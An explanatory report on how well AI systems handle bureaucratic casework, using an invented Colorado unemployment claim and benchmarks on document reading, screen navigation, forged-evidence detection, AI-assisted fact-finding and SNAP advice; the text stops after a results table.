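# AI handling of bureaucratic cases: what it requires, how current systems compare with sharp human generalists, and how soon the gap might close

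## What handling a case involves

A bureaucratic case is a person's or firm's claim, application or dispute that an office must decide under rules and then act on. For example, someone applies for a disability benefit, a builder asks for a permit, or a shopkeeper disputes a tax bill. The caseworker, who gathers the facts and decides, may be called an adjudicator, examiner or deputy, depending on the office. American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), a study of unemployment claims in Colorado.

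How much of this work AI systems can do, and how soon they might do most of it as well as a capable person, depends on what the work involves. Applying rules to facts, the usual short description, covers about one of its six steps.

### From intake to closure

An invented unemployment insurance claim illustrates the steps. It is modeled on Colorado's system, where workers can draw benefits if they earned enough in the qualifying period and lost their job through no fault of their own. A care worker quits her job at a nursing home. On the claim form, she writes that the nights had become too much for her and that she was hardly sleeping. Halfway through a sentence about something else, she adds that there were usually only two of them on the floor, which wasn't safe. The office notifies the employer, who replies that she walked out without notice and that her job was still open.

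The caseworker starts by reading the file, which contains both accounts, the wage records and perhaps a photo of a staff rota. Reading it well means noticing that half a sentence about staffing may matter more than everything around it.

The next step is fact-finding, which means asking the parties or searching records for what the file lacks. Here the missing facts are how many residents there were, how many staff the home normally had on at night, whether anything happened, and whether she left because of the staffing or only thought of it afterwards. In Colorado, fact-finding can take weeks as questions and answers go back and forth.

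The rules come in only at this stage. Colorado awards benefits to a worker who quits over unsatisfactory working conditions and refuses them to one who quits out of "dissatisfaction with standard working conditions". The care worker's case could fit either description. The state's digest of court rulings, the Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019), gives some idea of how to tell them apart. She needs an objective reason for leaving, not a personal one. She did not have to complain to her employer first. A 1993 ruling allowed an award only where conditions were worse than those of similar workers in the locality, but under a 2003 ruling a claimant who brings no evidence about other workplaces can still win if the rest of her evidence is good enough. The office has no duty to look for evidence about other workplaces, and a claimant who doesn't know it matters will probably not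 offer it.

The caseworker also has to plan the work, send the questions, follow up with the employer, meet the deadlines, write a decision with reasons, start or stop the payment, and close the file.

Some cases are exceptions, in which following a rule's wording is wrong because another rule, or the rule's purpose, requires something else. Suppose the home cut its night staff six months before the care worker quit. Under Colorado case law, a worker who acquiesces in a worse arrangement makes it part of her standard working conditions, and she may lose the award as a result. Staying at work for six months looks like acquiescence, but the courts found none when a town maintenance worker stayed that long, because he had spent the time pursuing a grievance and a lawsuit. If the care worker had been filing complaints all along, it would be wrong to conclude from the six months that she had acquiesced.

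The remaining step is to refer a case to a supervisor, a lawyer or a fraud team when the caseworker should not decide it alone. Either party may also appeal to an administrative law judge. In practice the steps overlap, and one surprising answer from the employer can send the caseworker back to the beginning of the file.

### Discretion

Rules rarely settle a whole case. Discretion is the caseworker's freedom to choose between the lawful outcomes that a rule leaves open. Goldsmith and Yang's *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) quotes an older, wider definition from Davis (1969), which covers an official's freedom to choose among "possible courses of action and inaction". Under that definition, a caseworker who never asks about the staffing has also made a choice, but it won't appear in the decision letter.

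The classic account of why discretion persists is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He examined teachers, police officers, lower-court judges, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature can promise benefits to people who leave unsafe jobs, but whether those people receive them depends on how several hundred caseworkers interpret half a sentence about staffing.

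Lipsky thought that writing more rules could backfire. In most welfare departments, the regulations were so long and changed so constantly that staff could be expected to follow only the basic tests of eligibility, and supervisors could enforce the rest only selectively. He also held that many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set of instructions, and that the public wants officials to show compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Finally, he thought that discretion supports officials' self-regard and lets clients believe that the person across the desk can help them. No improvement in machine reasoning would address this last point, because it does not depend on how hard the work is.

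The argument from difficulty can be tested against evidence. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, restate it as a problem of information. Nobody can write instructions for every case, so officials have to interpolate between the instructions they have. They think more capable information processing could in principle remove that dependence on people, but that this would endanger the mixture of moral outlooks among officials, who extend and correct one another. Goldsmith and Yang expect AI to redistribute discretion within government, not abolish it, by narrowing it in routine tasks and leaving the uncertain ones to people. However, the cases they summarise involve tools that advise an official, so they are weak evidence about a system that decides by itself.

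Lipsky's officials do not always use their discretion well. They have too many clients, so they learn to process people by type. A caseworker with forty claims waiting sees "walked out without notice", recognises the type, and moves on. Officials also sometimes take discretion they were not given. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, read the provisions for exceptions very liberally, and the plan failed. An AI system does not need to be able to reproduce this behaviour.

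There is also public work with little discretion in it at all. Lipsky's own example is the officer who handles gun permit applications.

### How much of the work is routine

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the mix for UK central government. They listed 377 online services run by 57 organisations and estimated that these handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many of them made by number-plate cameras and insurers. After excluding services that only provide information, they kept 201 in which an official has to decide something. These account for about 143 million transactions, or 15 percent of the total. The volumes are rough because government stopped publishing them in 2017, and the researchers estimated missing counts from visits to the service's web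 page.

To judge what AI could automate, a member of the team went through each service's web page and guidance, followed the application as a citizen would, and inferred what the office must do at the other end. The team matched that work to task descriptions from an international catalogue of occupations, about seven tasks per service. The commonest were clerical: sorting and filing information, verifying its accuracy, keeping computer records. Each task then counted as routine or non-routine, following a 2003 model from labour economics in which routine tasks are those that a programmer can express as explicit rules. A service's score is in effect a simple share:

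score = routine tasks ÷ all tasks

A service counted as highly automatable if it scored 0.75 or above, a threshold taken from earlier literature. Of the 201 services, 149 met that threshold, and they account for 84 percent of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute on each of those transactions would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually.

The 84 percent comes from classifying task descriptions. Straub and colleagues didn't test a system on any cases or measure how much of the work offices had already automated. A bigger problem is that they weighted every task equally. If a claim like the care worker's involves eight tasks, six of them clerical and the other two being to question the parties and to judge why she left, the service scores 6/8, or 0.75, and passes. Yet those two tasks may take most of the time and settle the outcome. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that they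 had no data on how long each task takes and that they worked from their desks without the offices' help. They also counted only new applications, so they included about 444,000 new claims a year for one disability benefit but not the work of maintaining almost 1.4 million existing ones.

Language models have since made the 2003 test look dated in the other direction, because they can work with free text that no programmer could write rules for. The study anticipated this, rating the potential of generative AI as medium in 14 and high in one of 20 services with a low share of routine tasks.

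The main difficulty in applying the scoring study to case handling is that it scores whole services, and cases within one service differ enormously. According to Magesh and colleagues, a layoff that the employer does not dispute needs little or no fact-finding. In their trial on past claims from people who had quit, caseworkers wanted to ask further questions in 87 percent of the claims. Both kinds of claim arrive on the same form and would get the same score. So the scoring study is decent evidence that clerical tasks make up much of the work, but it doesn't measure what share of cases is routine from beginning to end.

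An office cannot simply separate easy files from hard ones when they arrive, because what makes a file hard is often missing from it. In *Regalado v ICAO* (2025), a Colorado appeal, a deputy had refused a man benefits, and a hearing officer then took evidence on why his employer had discharged him. The office learned only at this second stage that he had not been discharged but had quit to take another job, which made it a different kind of case.

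### Two standards and an error rate

Handling a case "as well as a person" can mean at least two things. One is matching ordinary office practice, which is what real offices achieve with the staff, software and backlog they have. This can be a low bar. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates of a 20 to 40 percent error rate in the federal Labor Department's workers' compensation system. A more demanding standard is matching a sharp generalist, a person with strong general reasoning and no specialist background who has had the ordinary training for the post.

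A sharp generalist does not have a veteran's experience. Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words, and Magesh and colleagues repeat the story of a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. But one can expect a sharp generalist to notice the remark about staffing, suspect that it matters, look up the rule, and ask somebody when the rule does not settle it. A system might well do better than a swamped office on average and still miss that remark, which would meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

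Neither standard gives a meaning to "AI can handle most cases" until someone fixes an acceptable rate of error. Any system can decide every case if mistakes don't count, and a system that decides nothing makes none. Take 1,000 invented claims, of which 700 are undisputed layoffs and 300 are disputed quits, and a system that is right on 99 percent of the layoffs and 70 percent of the quits. If it decides everything, it gets 7 layoffs and 90 quits wrong, an error rate of 9.7 percent. If it decides only the layoffs and passes the quits to people, its error rate is 1 percent. The same system therefore handles all cases for an office that tolerates one error in ten, and 70 percent of them for an office that tolerates one in a hundred. (The technical terms are coverage, for the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk, for the share of those it gets wrong.)

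Even a 1% error rate across the UK's 143 million transactions would mean 1.43 million wrong decisions a year. An office might reasonably set separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong awards, because a care worker wrongly refused benefits may miss her rent, while a wrong award costs the public some money.

### The AI terms

A language model is an AI system that is trained to predict text, and often images, and can answer questions and follow instructions. Given the care worker's form and the employer's reply, it can summarise the dispute or draft a letter. By itself it only produces output, so it cannot send the letter.

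An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can read, act, see the result and act again. It could open the wage record, send the employer a question, wait for the answer and then decide what to do next.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reports an analysis of improvements made after training, including tool use, prompting methods and the software built around a model. Most improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, often for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A test result therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and the same model may do much better or worse in a different one.

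A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Good scores do not guarantee equally good work in an office, where inputs are messier and the software is old. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried out a fraud-detection model. The model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's findings.

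## Reading documents, images and screens

Before anyone can apply a rule to the care worker's claim, a person or a system has to extract the relevant facts from her file, such as the date of her last shift and the number of staff on the rota that night. Her file is small and fairly clean, but many are not. In the FedScoop opinion piece *AI can help government work better*, Paul Decker, head of the research firm Mathematica, describes eligibility workers who spend hours on scanned pay stubs, leases and medical records, some of them blurry phone photos, and then type the same details into several systems.

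### From a page to a set of facts

Older systems work in three steps. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the marks on the page into characters, each with a position. Layout analysis groups the characters into lines, columns and table cells, and matches labels to values. Field extraction then copies the values into a database, usually by fixed patterns, such as "take the date to the right of 'last day worked'". Each step uses the previous step's output, so errors carry forward. For example, if the care worker photographed the rota at an angle, layout analysis may put a correctly read name in the neighbouring column, and the record will then show three people on a night when there were two.

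*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much layout matters by giving models the text of government forms in two versions, one as a plain run of words and one with spaces that kept the columns in place. Models that were already above 90 percent accuracy gained 3 to 8 percentage points from the spacing, and weaker models gained up to 18.

The newer approach uses a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The model divides the page image into small patches, converts them into numbers, and writes out the requested fields as text, using the whole page as context. It has no separate layout step that could go wrong. The context should help most with handwriting. Software that looks at one shape at a time fails on joined letters, but the model can use the rest of the sentence to work out a scrawled word, as a person would. The same ability can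 lead it to write a plausible word that isn't on the page, and these errors look no different from correct output.

In an extreme case, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) trained a small open model on synthetic cheques all dated in 2024. When they tried it on 400 cheques from another collection, it gave the date 06/05/2024 for every one.

Bundles of documents are harder for both approaches. An office may receive sixty pages in one upload, and the system must find where each document begins, identify it, and link it to the right person. The older pipeline first needs a classifier, then a set of patterns for each type of document. A vision-language model can take many pages at once, but a weak one can become less accurate over a long list of fields. Barzelay and colleagues tested two small models that were 2.1 and 1.4 times as accurate on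 the first quarter of a form's fields as on the last. Their forms had one page each, so the result is at most weak evidence about accuracy late in a long bundle.

### Results on forms and photographs

VAREX tests models on forms that are fairly close to real agency paperwork. IBM researchers took blank forms from US federal and state agencies and had a program fill them with invented values, so they knew the right answer for nearly every field. They then asked 20 models to return the values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models working from page images. It got 98.0 percent of fields exactly right, and every field right on 82.8 percent of the 1,777 forms. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key, which the researchers think is wrong for about 1.5 percent of fields.

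They also cut the resolution to a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.7 points, GPT-4o lost 29.1, and the open model Qwen3-VL 8B lost 39.7. So a poor upload can badly hurt one system's performance and barely affect another's, and an office would not learn this from scores on clean pages.

The VAREX forms are crisp digital pages without handwriting or scanning defects. The researchers removed the tick boxes because they did not display reliably, but this omission matters because a tick box often decides which rule applies. On synthetic insurance applications with 36 fields, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 read only 48 percent of the tick boxes correctly from the image. A far smaller open model that they had trained on 4,000 of the same forms got 99 percent right. Both models scored about 93 percent on ordinary text fields. An office with thousands of old copies of one form, and the correct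 answers to them, could probably fix this weakness cheaply by training a model on them.

The same team's main test is one of the few direct comparisons of the old and new approaches. It used 750 synthetic cheques, each with fields for payee, amount, date and bank. The F1 score in the table combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of all correct values that the system found. A perfect score is 1.

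| System | F1 | Cheques with all four fields right |
|---|---|---|
| OCR and fixed patterns | 0.395 | 0.0% |
| OCR and GPT-4.1 | 0.917 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4.1 reading the image | 0.909 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on about 3,000 cheques | 0.985 | 88.9% |

Adding a language model after the OCR made a very large difference, but removing the OCR made very little. The date was the main difficulty. The commercial models tended to return everything on the cheque that looked like a date, and five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions raised its date accuracy only from about 79 to 81 percent. A benefits form presents the same problem, with a date of birth, a last day worked and a date of signature on one page.

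*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) covers 58 models on 1,475 pages, including models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version, and a "real" version, which the researchers made by photographing printouts, photocopies and screens or by passing screenshots through social media. The score, out of 100, averages accuracy on text, tables and mathematical formulas. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest on the real pages, at 75.73. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.27 on those pages and 82.99 on the clean ones. Between clean and real pages, general vision-language models lost 9.3 points on average and specialist systems that work in several stages lost 14.2, which fits the idea that errors carry over from one stage to the next.

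These scores understate how well the models would do for a benefits office, which rarely needs formulas. Tables matter more, and on those the best model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 87 across the three versions, though it scored only 60 on putting the parts of a page in the right order. Some errors are also hard to notice. One model left a category and its 25 percent weight out of a table but kept the rows around it, so someone who saw only the output would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

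None of these three tests had people read the same pages, so they give no human error rate for comparison. A sharp generalist copying a dozen fields from a clear form would presumably make very few mistakes, and more after six hours of copying.

### Small errors in large files

If a system reads each field correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that a file with *n* fields contains no error is *p* to the power *n*. At 99 percent accuracy and 40 fields:

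0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of the files therefore contain at least one wrong fact. To get 95 percent of such files entirely right, the system would need about 99.87 percent accuracy per field.

Errors are not fully independent, because one blurred page can spoil several fields together. For a given accuracy, this clustering leaves more files without errors. At 99 percent accuracy, a 40-field file has 0.4 errors on average, and if errors always came four at a time, only about one file in ten would have any. The VAREX results, however, are close to what independent errors would produce. Its forms average about twelve fields, so independent errors at 98 percent accuracy would leave 78 percent of forms perfect, compared with the 82.8 percent that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved. At the same accuracy, again assuming independent errors, a 40-field file would have no errors 45 percent of the time.

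Many errors, such as a wrong digit in the care worker's phone number, do little harm, but an error in her last day of work could move her claim outside the qualifying period. The system usually can't distinguish which kind of error it has made, which is why documents are checked against each other.

Suppose each of the 40 facts appears in two documents, and the system reads each copy with 99 percent accuracy. It will misread both copies of a given fact only once in 10,000 times, and even then the two wrong values will usually differ, so nearly every misreading will show up as a mismatch. But with 80 readings per file, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent, so more than half of the files will raise a query. A person or a system then has to look at the two pages again, which will settle most of these queries.

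Cross-checking can't verify a fact that appears only once, like the care worker's half sentence about staffing. It also fails when one document copies an error from another, as when the employer copies a wrong leaving date from the claim form. Genuine documents also routinely disagree, as when a payslip shows gross pay and a bank statement shows the net deposit. If the worker says she resigned on Friday and the employer says she never came in on Thursday, the mismatch is part of the dispute, and reading the documents more accurately won't resolve it.

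### What agencies report about their own pilots

King County, Washington, tried an AI system that redacts sensitive personal information from applications for its senior property tax exemption. According to StateTech's *State and Local Agencies Deploy Artificial Intelligence for Document Processing* (2025), the county's director of data strategy, Grace Preyapongpisan, said the system cut the time per application from 30 minutes to under five seconds and worked on 96 percent of documents.

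These are the county's own estimates, and it did not define success. The five seconds cover only the machine's processing, not human review. Preyapongpisan also said the county would not put such a tool into production without a human reviewer to validate everything, and a reviewer checking for a missed social security number may have to read the whole page anyway. The tool probably does save staff time, but much less than the headline figure suggests. Redaction is also easier than establishing facts, because it doesn't require reconciling one page with another.

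The county made a more modest attempt to extract facts, using a tool that reads medical examiners' reports and proposes codes for staff to approve or reject (King County, 2024). At the time, the tool covered 7 fields out of hundreds.

Figures from other agencies need similar care. StateTech reports an average document verification rate of 84 percent at Covered California, the state's health insurance exchange, and 65 to 70 percent automation of document handling at California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Both figures seem to measure coverage, the share of documents handled automatically, and neither comes with an error rate. GovTech's *Marin County Turns to AI to ID Property Tax Errors* reports that officials in the California county claim about 99 percent accuracy for a $40 pilot that searched land deeds for tax classification errors. That is good value if the accuracy holds up, but the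 office was again assessing its own work.

### Reading the screen

Half of the file may be stored in the office's own software. If that software has a programming interface, an agent can request the wage record directly. Much old case-management software has none, so the agent has to use the screen as a caseworker does, finding the right box and clicking on it.

Researchers call this skill grounding and measure it separately from document reading. In the usual test, the model gets a screenshot and a short instruction, and passes if it clicks inside the right box. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes two such tests. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks on ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 on dense, high-resolution professional software. By its developers' account, the system in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) scored 97.5 percent on ScreenSpot-V2 and 76.6 percent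 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

The drop on dense screens matters a lot over a run of clicks. If a wrong click were final, ten clicks would all land with a probability of 78 percent at the first rate and 7 percent at the second. A wrong click usually isn't final, because an agent sees the result and can try again, unless it has just closed the claim. (Tests of whole computer tasks, such as OSWorld 2.0, pick up this ability to recover, along with planning.)

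In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), which focuses on spatial reasoning about screens, people chose the right target 96.9 percent of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, hit it 32.4 percent of the time. The models had to give an exact point, while people were scored on selecting the target, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points. Specialised training seems to help more than size does. In *GUI-360°* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 20 and 30 percent at locating controls in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, while small models trained for the task passed 50 percent.

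None of these tests uses an old benefits system, whose screens have codes as labels and rows of identical boxes. Those screens seem closer to the dense software on which models do worse. A sharp generalist would need a few weeks to learn the codes but would hardly ever have trouble finding the right box.

### Forged and AI-generated evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the documents are genuine, but the care worker's photo of the rota could be fake, and so could the employer's copy. People can use the same tools to write more claims and to fake the evidence for them.

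Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as damaged goods, dented cars and receipts. They had six image generators make a counterpart of each, then showed 136 members of the public a mixture of images, half real and half fake. People got 64.8 percent right. They did no better than guessing on images from the best generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, detecting 48.5 percent. Thinking longer didn't help. The fastest fifth of answers were 72 percent correct and the slowest fifth 61 percent.

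The four AI models in the study never called a real photo fake, but they missed most of the fakes and caught an average of 5.9 percent of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also tended to be less accurate when they reported more confidence, while people's confidence rose with their accuracy.

Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 photos an office receives are fake. At the error rates in this study, people would catch 13 of the fakes and wrongly accuse about 350 honest claimants. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the four models, would catch about 12 and accuse nobody. However, the test included only 200 real photos, so it could have missed a false-alarm rate of one percent, which would mean about ten honest people accused. On these assumptions, the model still screens much better than people do. But a forger can choose the image generator, and the model would catch only about 3 of the 20 fakes if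 they were made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Documents, unlike photos of dented cars, contain details that can be checked against each other. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people and five models on 935 receipts made with OpenAI's tools and 300 genuine ones. The people were better than most of the models at noticing visual oddities, but Claude Sonnet 4 was better than the people at identifying the fakes, with an F1 of 0.975. This was largely because the image generator had drawn the numbers without calculating them, so the totals were wrong. Results varied widely between models, with Grok 4 flagging 90 percent of the genuine receipts as fake and Llama 4 Scout missing 89 percent of the fakes. Checking the arithmetic also won't catch a forger who makes sure the totals are correct.

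Editing a genuine document avoids the arithmetic problem, because most of the numbers stay the same. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI agents replace the name, address and account numbers in 47 genuine pay stubs, bank statements and tax forms, and leave the amounts and dates alone. This produced three packages, each for a fictitious loan applicant. Three experienced loan reviewers each checked one package without knowing that anything was false. In 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6 percent), they raised a concern that pointed to the forgery.

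All 14 came from numbers that disagreed, not from the look of a page. The reviewers reported a clashing account number in 9 of 23 judgements when the clash was within a single file, but in 5 of 78 when it was only between files. These experienced people were therefore poor at the cross-checking that large files need. Several complained of odd backgrounds on statements, but the genuine statements had the same shading. The sample was tiny, with three freelancers on a flat fee of $25 or $30, and the packages contained no genuine files for comparison. The researchers also work under the name of Scam.ai, a detection company with an interest in the result. Still, a program can easily compare identifiers across forty files once it has read them correctly, a task that is tedious for a person. Neither would catch a forger who changed every number consistently.

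Small edits to an image leave even fewer traces. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to replace totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes 50.1 percent of the time.

Issuers could get around this by marking documents before anyone can alter them. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes an invisible watermark that breaks where somebody changes the image. On 100 forged document pages, the detector located the altered areas with an F1 of 0.955, even though they typically covered less than one percent of the page. After ordinary JPEG compression at a fairly high quality setting, F1 fell to 0.319, and claimants' photos routinely arrive compressed. The watermark also doesn't help with the millions of payslips and rotas that nobody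 marked.

Ren and colleagues suggest testing independent confirmation from the source alongside human review. A caseworker who doubts the photo of the rota can check it without relying on how convincing it looks, by asking the nursing home for that night's payroll records or asking the colleague named on it.

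## Finding out what the file does not say

A caseworker may ask for more information because a photo looks suspicious. More often, they ask because both parties have told the truth but left out the fact the decision depends on. The care worker's claim shows how fact-finding proceeds in such a case.

### Six steps on one claim

The caseworker first has to notice what is missing. The care worker wrote that there were usually only two of them on the floor, and the employer's reply doesn't mention staffing. Nothing in the file marks the omission, and a search for contradictions would miss it because the two accounts don't conflict on this point.

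The caseworker then judges whether the missing fact could change the outcome. Roughly, a question is worth asking when

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the answer will replace a wrong decision with a right one, *L* is the harm that the wrong decision would do, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose the caseworker would refuse the claim on the present file, the staffing facts have a 30 percent chance of showing that refusal to be wrong, and a wrong refusal would cost the care worker $6,000. Asking about staffing is then worth $1,800, far more than a few minutes' work and a week's wait. Asking what time her shift began has perhaps one chance in a thousand of correcting the decision, so it is worth $6. A good caseworker's choices are probably close to those this calculation would recommend, although nobody in a benefits office does it.

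The value of one question can depend on the answer to another. The care worker did not have to complain before she quit, but if the home cut its night staff six months before she left, any complaints she made may show that she never acquiesced in the change. The caseworker should therefore find out when the staffing changed before deciding whether to ask about complaints.

Choosing whom to ask means working out who knows the answer and who has a reason to distort it. Only the care worker knows why she left. The home can report how many people worked each night, and its payroll records are better evidence than its manager's memory because they predate the dispute.

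The next step is wording the questions. The care worker can tell which answer would help her case if she is asked "Did you leave because the staffing was unsafe?", but not if she is asked "What made you decide to leave that day?" An employer asked "Was staffing adequate?" will say yes, so it is better to request the number of staff and residents for each night of her last month.

Suppose the employer writes back that staffing met all requirements. The caseworker also has to notice that this doesn't answer the question, because it contains no numbers. The care worker writes that a resident fell one night while both staff were in another room, and that things had been like this since March. The fall supports her account, but "since March" creates a new problem because she stayed for six months afterwards. The question about complaints is now worth asking.

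The last step is to stop asking for more information. Once the payroll shows two staff for 40 residents instead of the previous four staff, and the care worker has sent copies of her complaints, another letter about the fall would only delay the decision and leave her without benefits for longer.

Researchers can test the steps up to the wording of the question on old files. For the later ones somebody has to reply.

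### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues chose fact-finding for their trial after watching Colorado's caseworkers work. Many caseworkers had built their own banks of questions, in Excel for example. They searched for a suitable question, pasted it into the case management system and edited it to fit the claim. New staff took a long time to learn which questions would get the facts they needed.

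The researchers built a tool from two models. The first read the claim and the employer's reply and suggested topics to ask about, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The caseworker chose from these topics or typed other instructions, and the second model drafted the questions. The caseworker could then edit or delete these questions and add others.

Both models were versions of Llama-3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The agencies required all claims data to stay inside Colorado's own computing environment, so the researchers could not use the stronger commercial models that run on their developers' servers. Instead, they fine-tuned the small model, training it further on examples of this one task. The state's records contained plenty of real questions but not the instructions that might have produced them, so the researchers used larger models to write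 plausible instructions based on the questions. They used only claims handled by people whom managers had named as among the most experienced, and had a larger model tidy the wording. They trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 such examples.

This method teaches a model which questions experienced caseworkers asked. It doesn't teach which of those questions turned out to matter.

For the trial, eight caseworkers drafted questions for 200 past claims from people who had quit. Each claim went to four caseworkers, two working with the tool and two without. The caseworkers switched every week, so the researchers could compare each person's drafts with and without the tool. The researchers collected 788 of the 800 planned drafts because the agency promoted one caseworker midway.

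Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires. Each time, they saw a claim and two questionnaires for it, and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing whether a person or a model had written either. Some pairs included the questionnaire the office had sent when the claim came in, or a draft by the models alone.

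The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that chance alone could easily produce (*p* = 0.8). Caseworkers finished some easy claims faster, but on complicated ones they spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. With the tool, they asked slightly more questions per questionnaire (4.3 against 3.8) but were no more likely to send one.

The reviewers' choices are harder to interpret:

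| Questionnaires compared | Reviewers preferred | Comparisons | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker with the tool, caseworker alone | neither clearly | 750 | 0.37 |
| Models alone, historical | models 54%, historical 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Caseworker alone, historical | caseworker 56%, historical 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Caseworker with the tool, models alone | caseworker with the tool, strongly | 202 | below 0.001 |

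The models seem to have written better questions than the office had sent in practice, yet they didn't help the caseworkers write better ones. The third row largely explains this. The caseworkers in the trial also did better than the historical questionnaires without AI, so those questionnaires were easy to improve on.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the caseworkers did so well. The eight may have been better than average, since the agency did not pick them at random. They also had no backlog and worked on a screen that put all the relevant information in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations, but all of them suggest that the tool would help more in an overloaded office full of new staff than it did here.

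The historical questionnaires represent the lower standard, ordinary office practice. The trial's caseworkers had time to think, so their work is closer to the higher standard. The models alone probably met the lower standard, though with 90 comparisons and a *p*-value of 0.1, the result could be due to chance. They did not meet the higher standard, because reviewers also preferred the caseworkers' unaided drafts to the models' drafts. Magesh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model performs "similarly to an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions", which is hard to reconcile with their own comparison.

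### Who benefited

Two of the caseworkers said the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. With its help they asked 1.1 more questions on average, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided questionnaires were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

This result would be valuable if confirmed, since a claimant's chances should not depend on who handles the file. But it is based on two people, and the researchers grouped the caseworkers by their answers to a survey about the tool. They suggest that the tool may especially help less experienced staff, which is plausible, but they did not group people by experience.

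The same survey shows why an office should not judge a tool by asking its users. All eight caseworkers called it very or somewhat useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it saved them time. They did not accept its drafts blindly, though. They sent the first draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it entirely in 1 percent of cases.

The trial used old claims, so nobody received its questions. It therefore doesn't show whether better questions would have brought better answers, fewer rounds of letters or more correct decisions. It is also weak evidence of what current models can do, because it used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might suggest topics that even the better caseworkers missed. But Colorado's privacy rules would still apply to it, so for many offices the relevant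 comparison is with the best model they can run on their own machines.

Magesh and colleagues also suggest that a model could read the claim form while the claimant fills it in and prompt for anything missing. If the care worker typed that there were only two of them on the floor, the form would prompt her for how many there normally were and when that had changed. She is already at the keyboard and remembers the details, so the office might save a round of letters. The researchers did not test this.

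### Advice on food assistance

The Colorado models could draft questions but never had to deal with a reply. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests models in conversation. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance scheme once known as food stamps. The federal government funds SNAP and the states run it, so the rules on income, work and renewal differ by state. Vals AI's overview page, *Vals Public Sector*, credits the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America as partners in the benchmark.

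There are 459 scenarios, and Vals AI uses a random 230 of them for its published results. Each begins with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. Each scenario also includes details that the person has not mentioned yet, such as the size of the bonus and how often the employer pays one. For each scenario, policy experts checked a list of points that a reliable answer should make, with six or seven points on average.

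In each test, the model being tested advises a client played by GPT-5.5, which supplies details from its notes. Claude Opus 4.7 judges which of the experts' points the advice covered, and the score is the share of points covered.

Vals AI ran twelve models under four conditions: with neither web search nor a conversation, with search only, with conversation only, and with both. The table averages the scores of these twelve models on the current version of the benchmark, 1.1, and on version 1, which is in the archived edition of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). Vals AI's own averages for version 1 are a point or two higher because they include a thirteenth model.

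| Condition | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Web search only | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation only | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Both | 55.0% | 58.4% |

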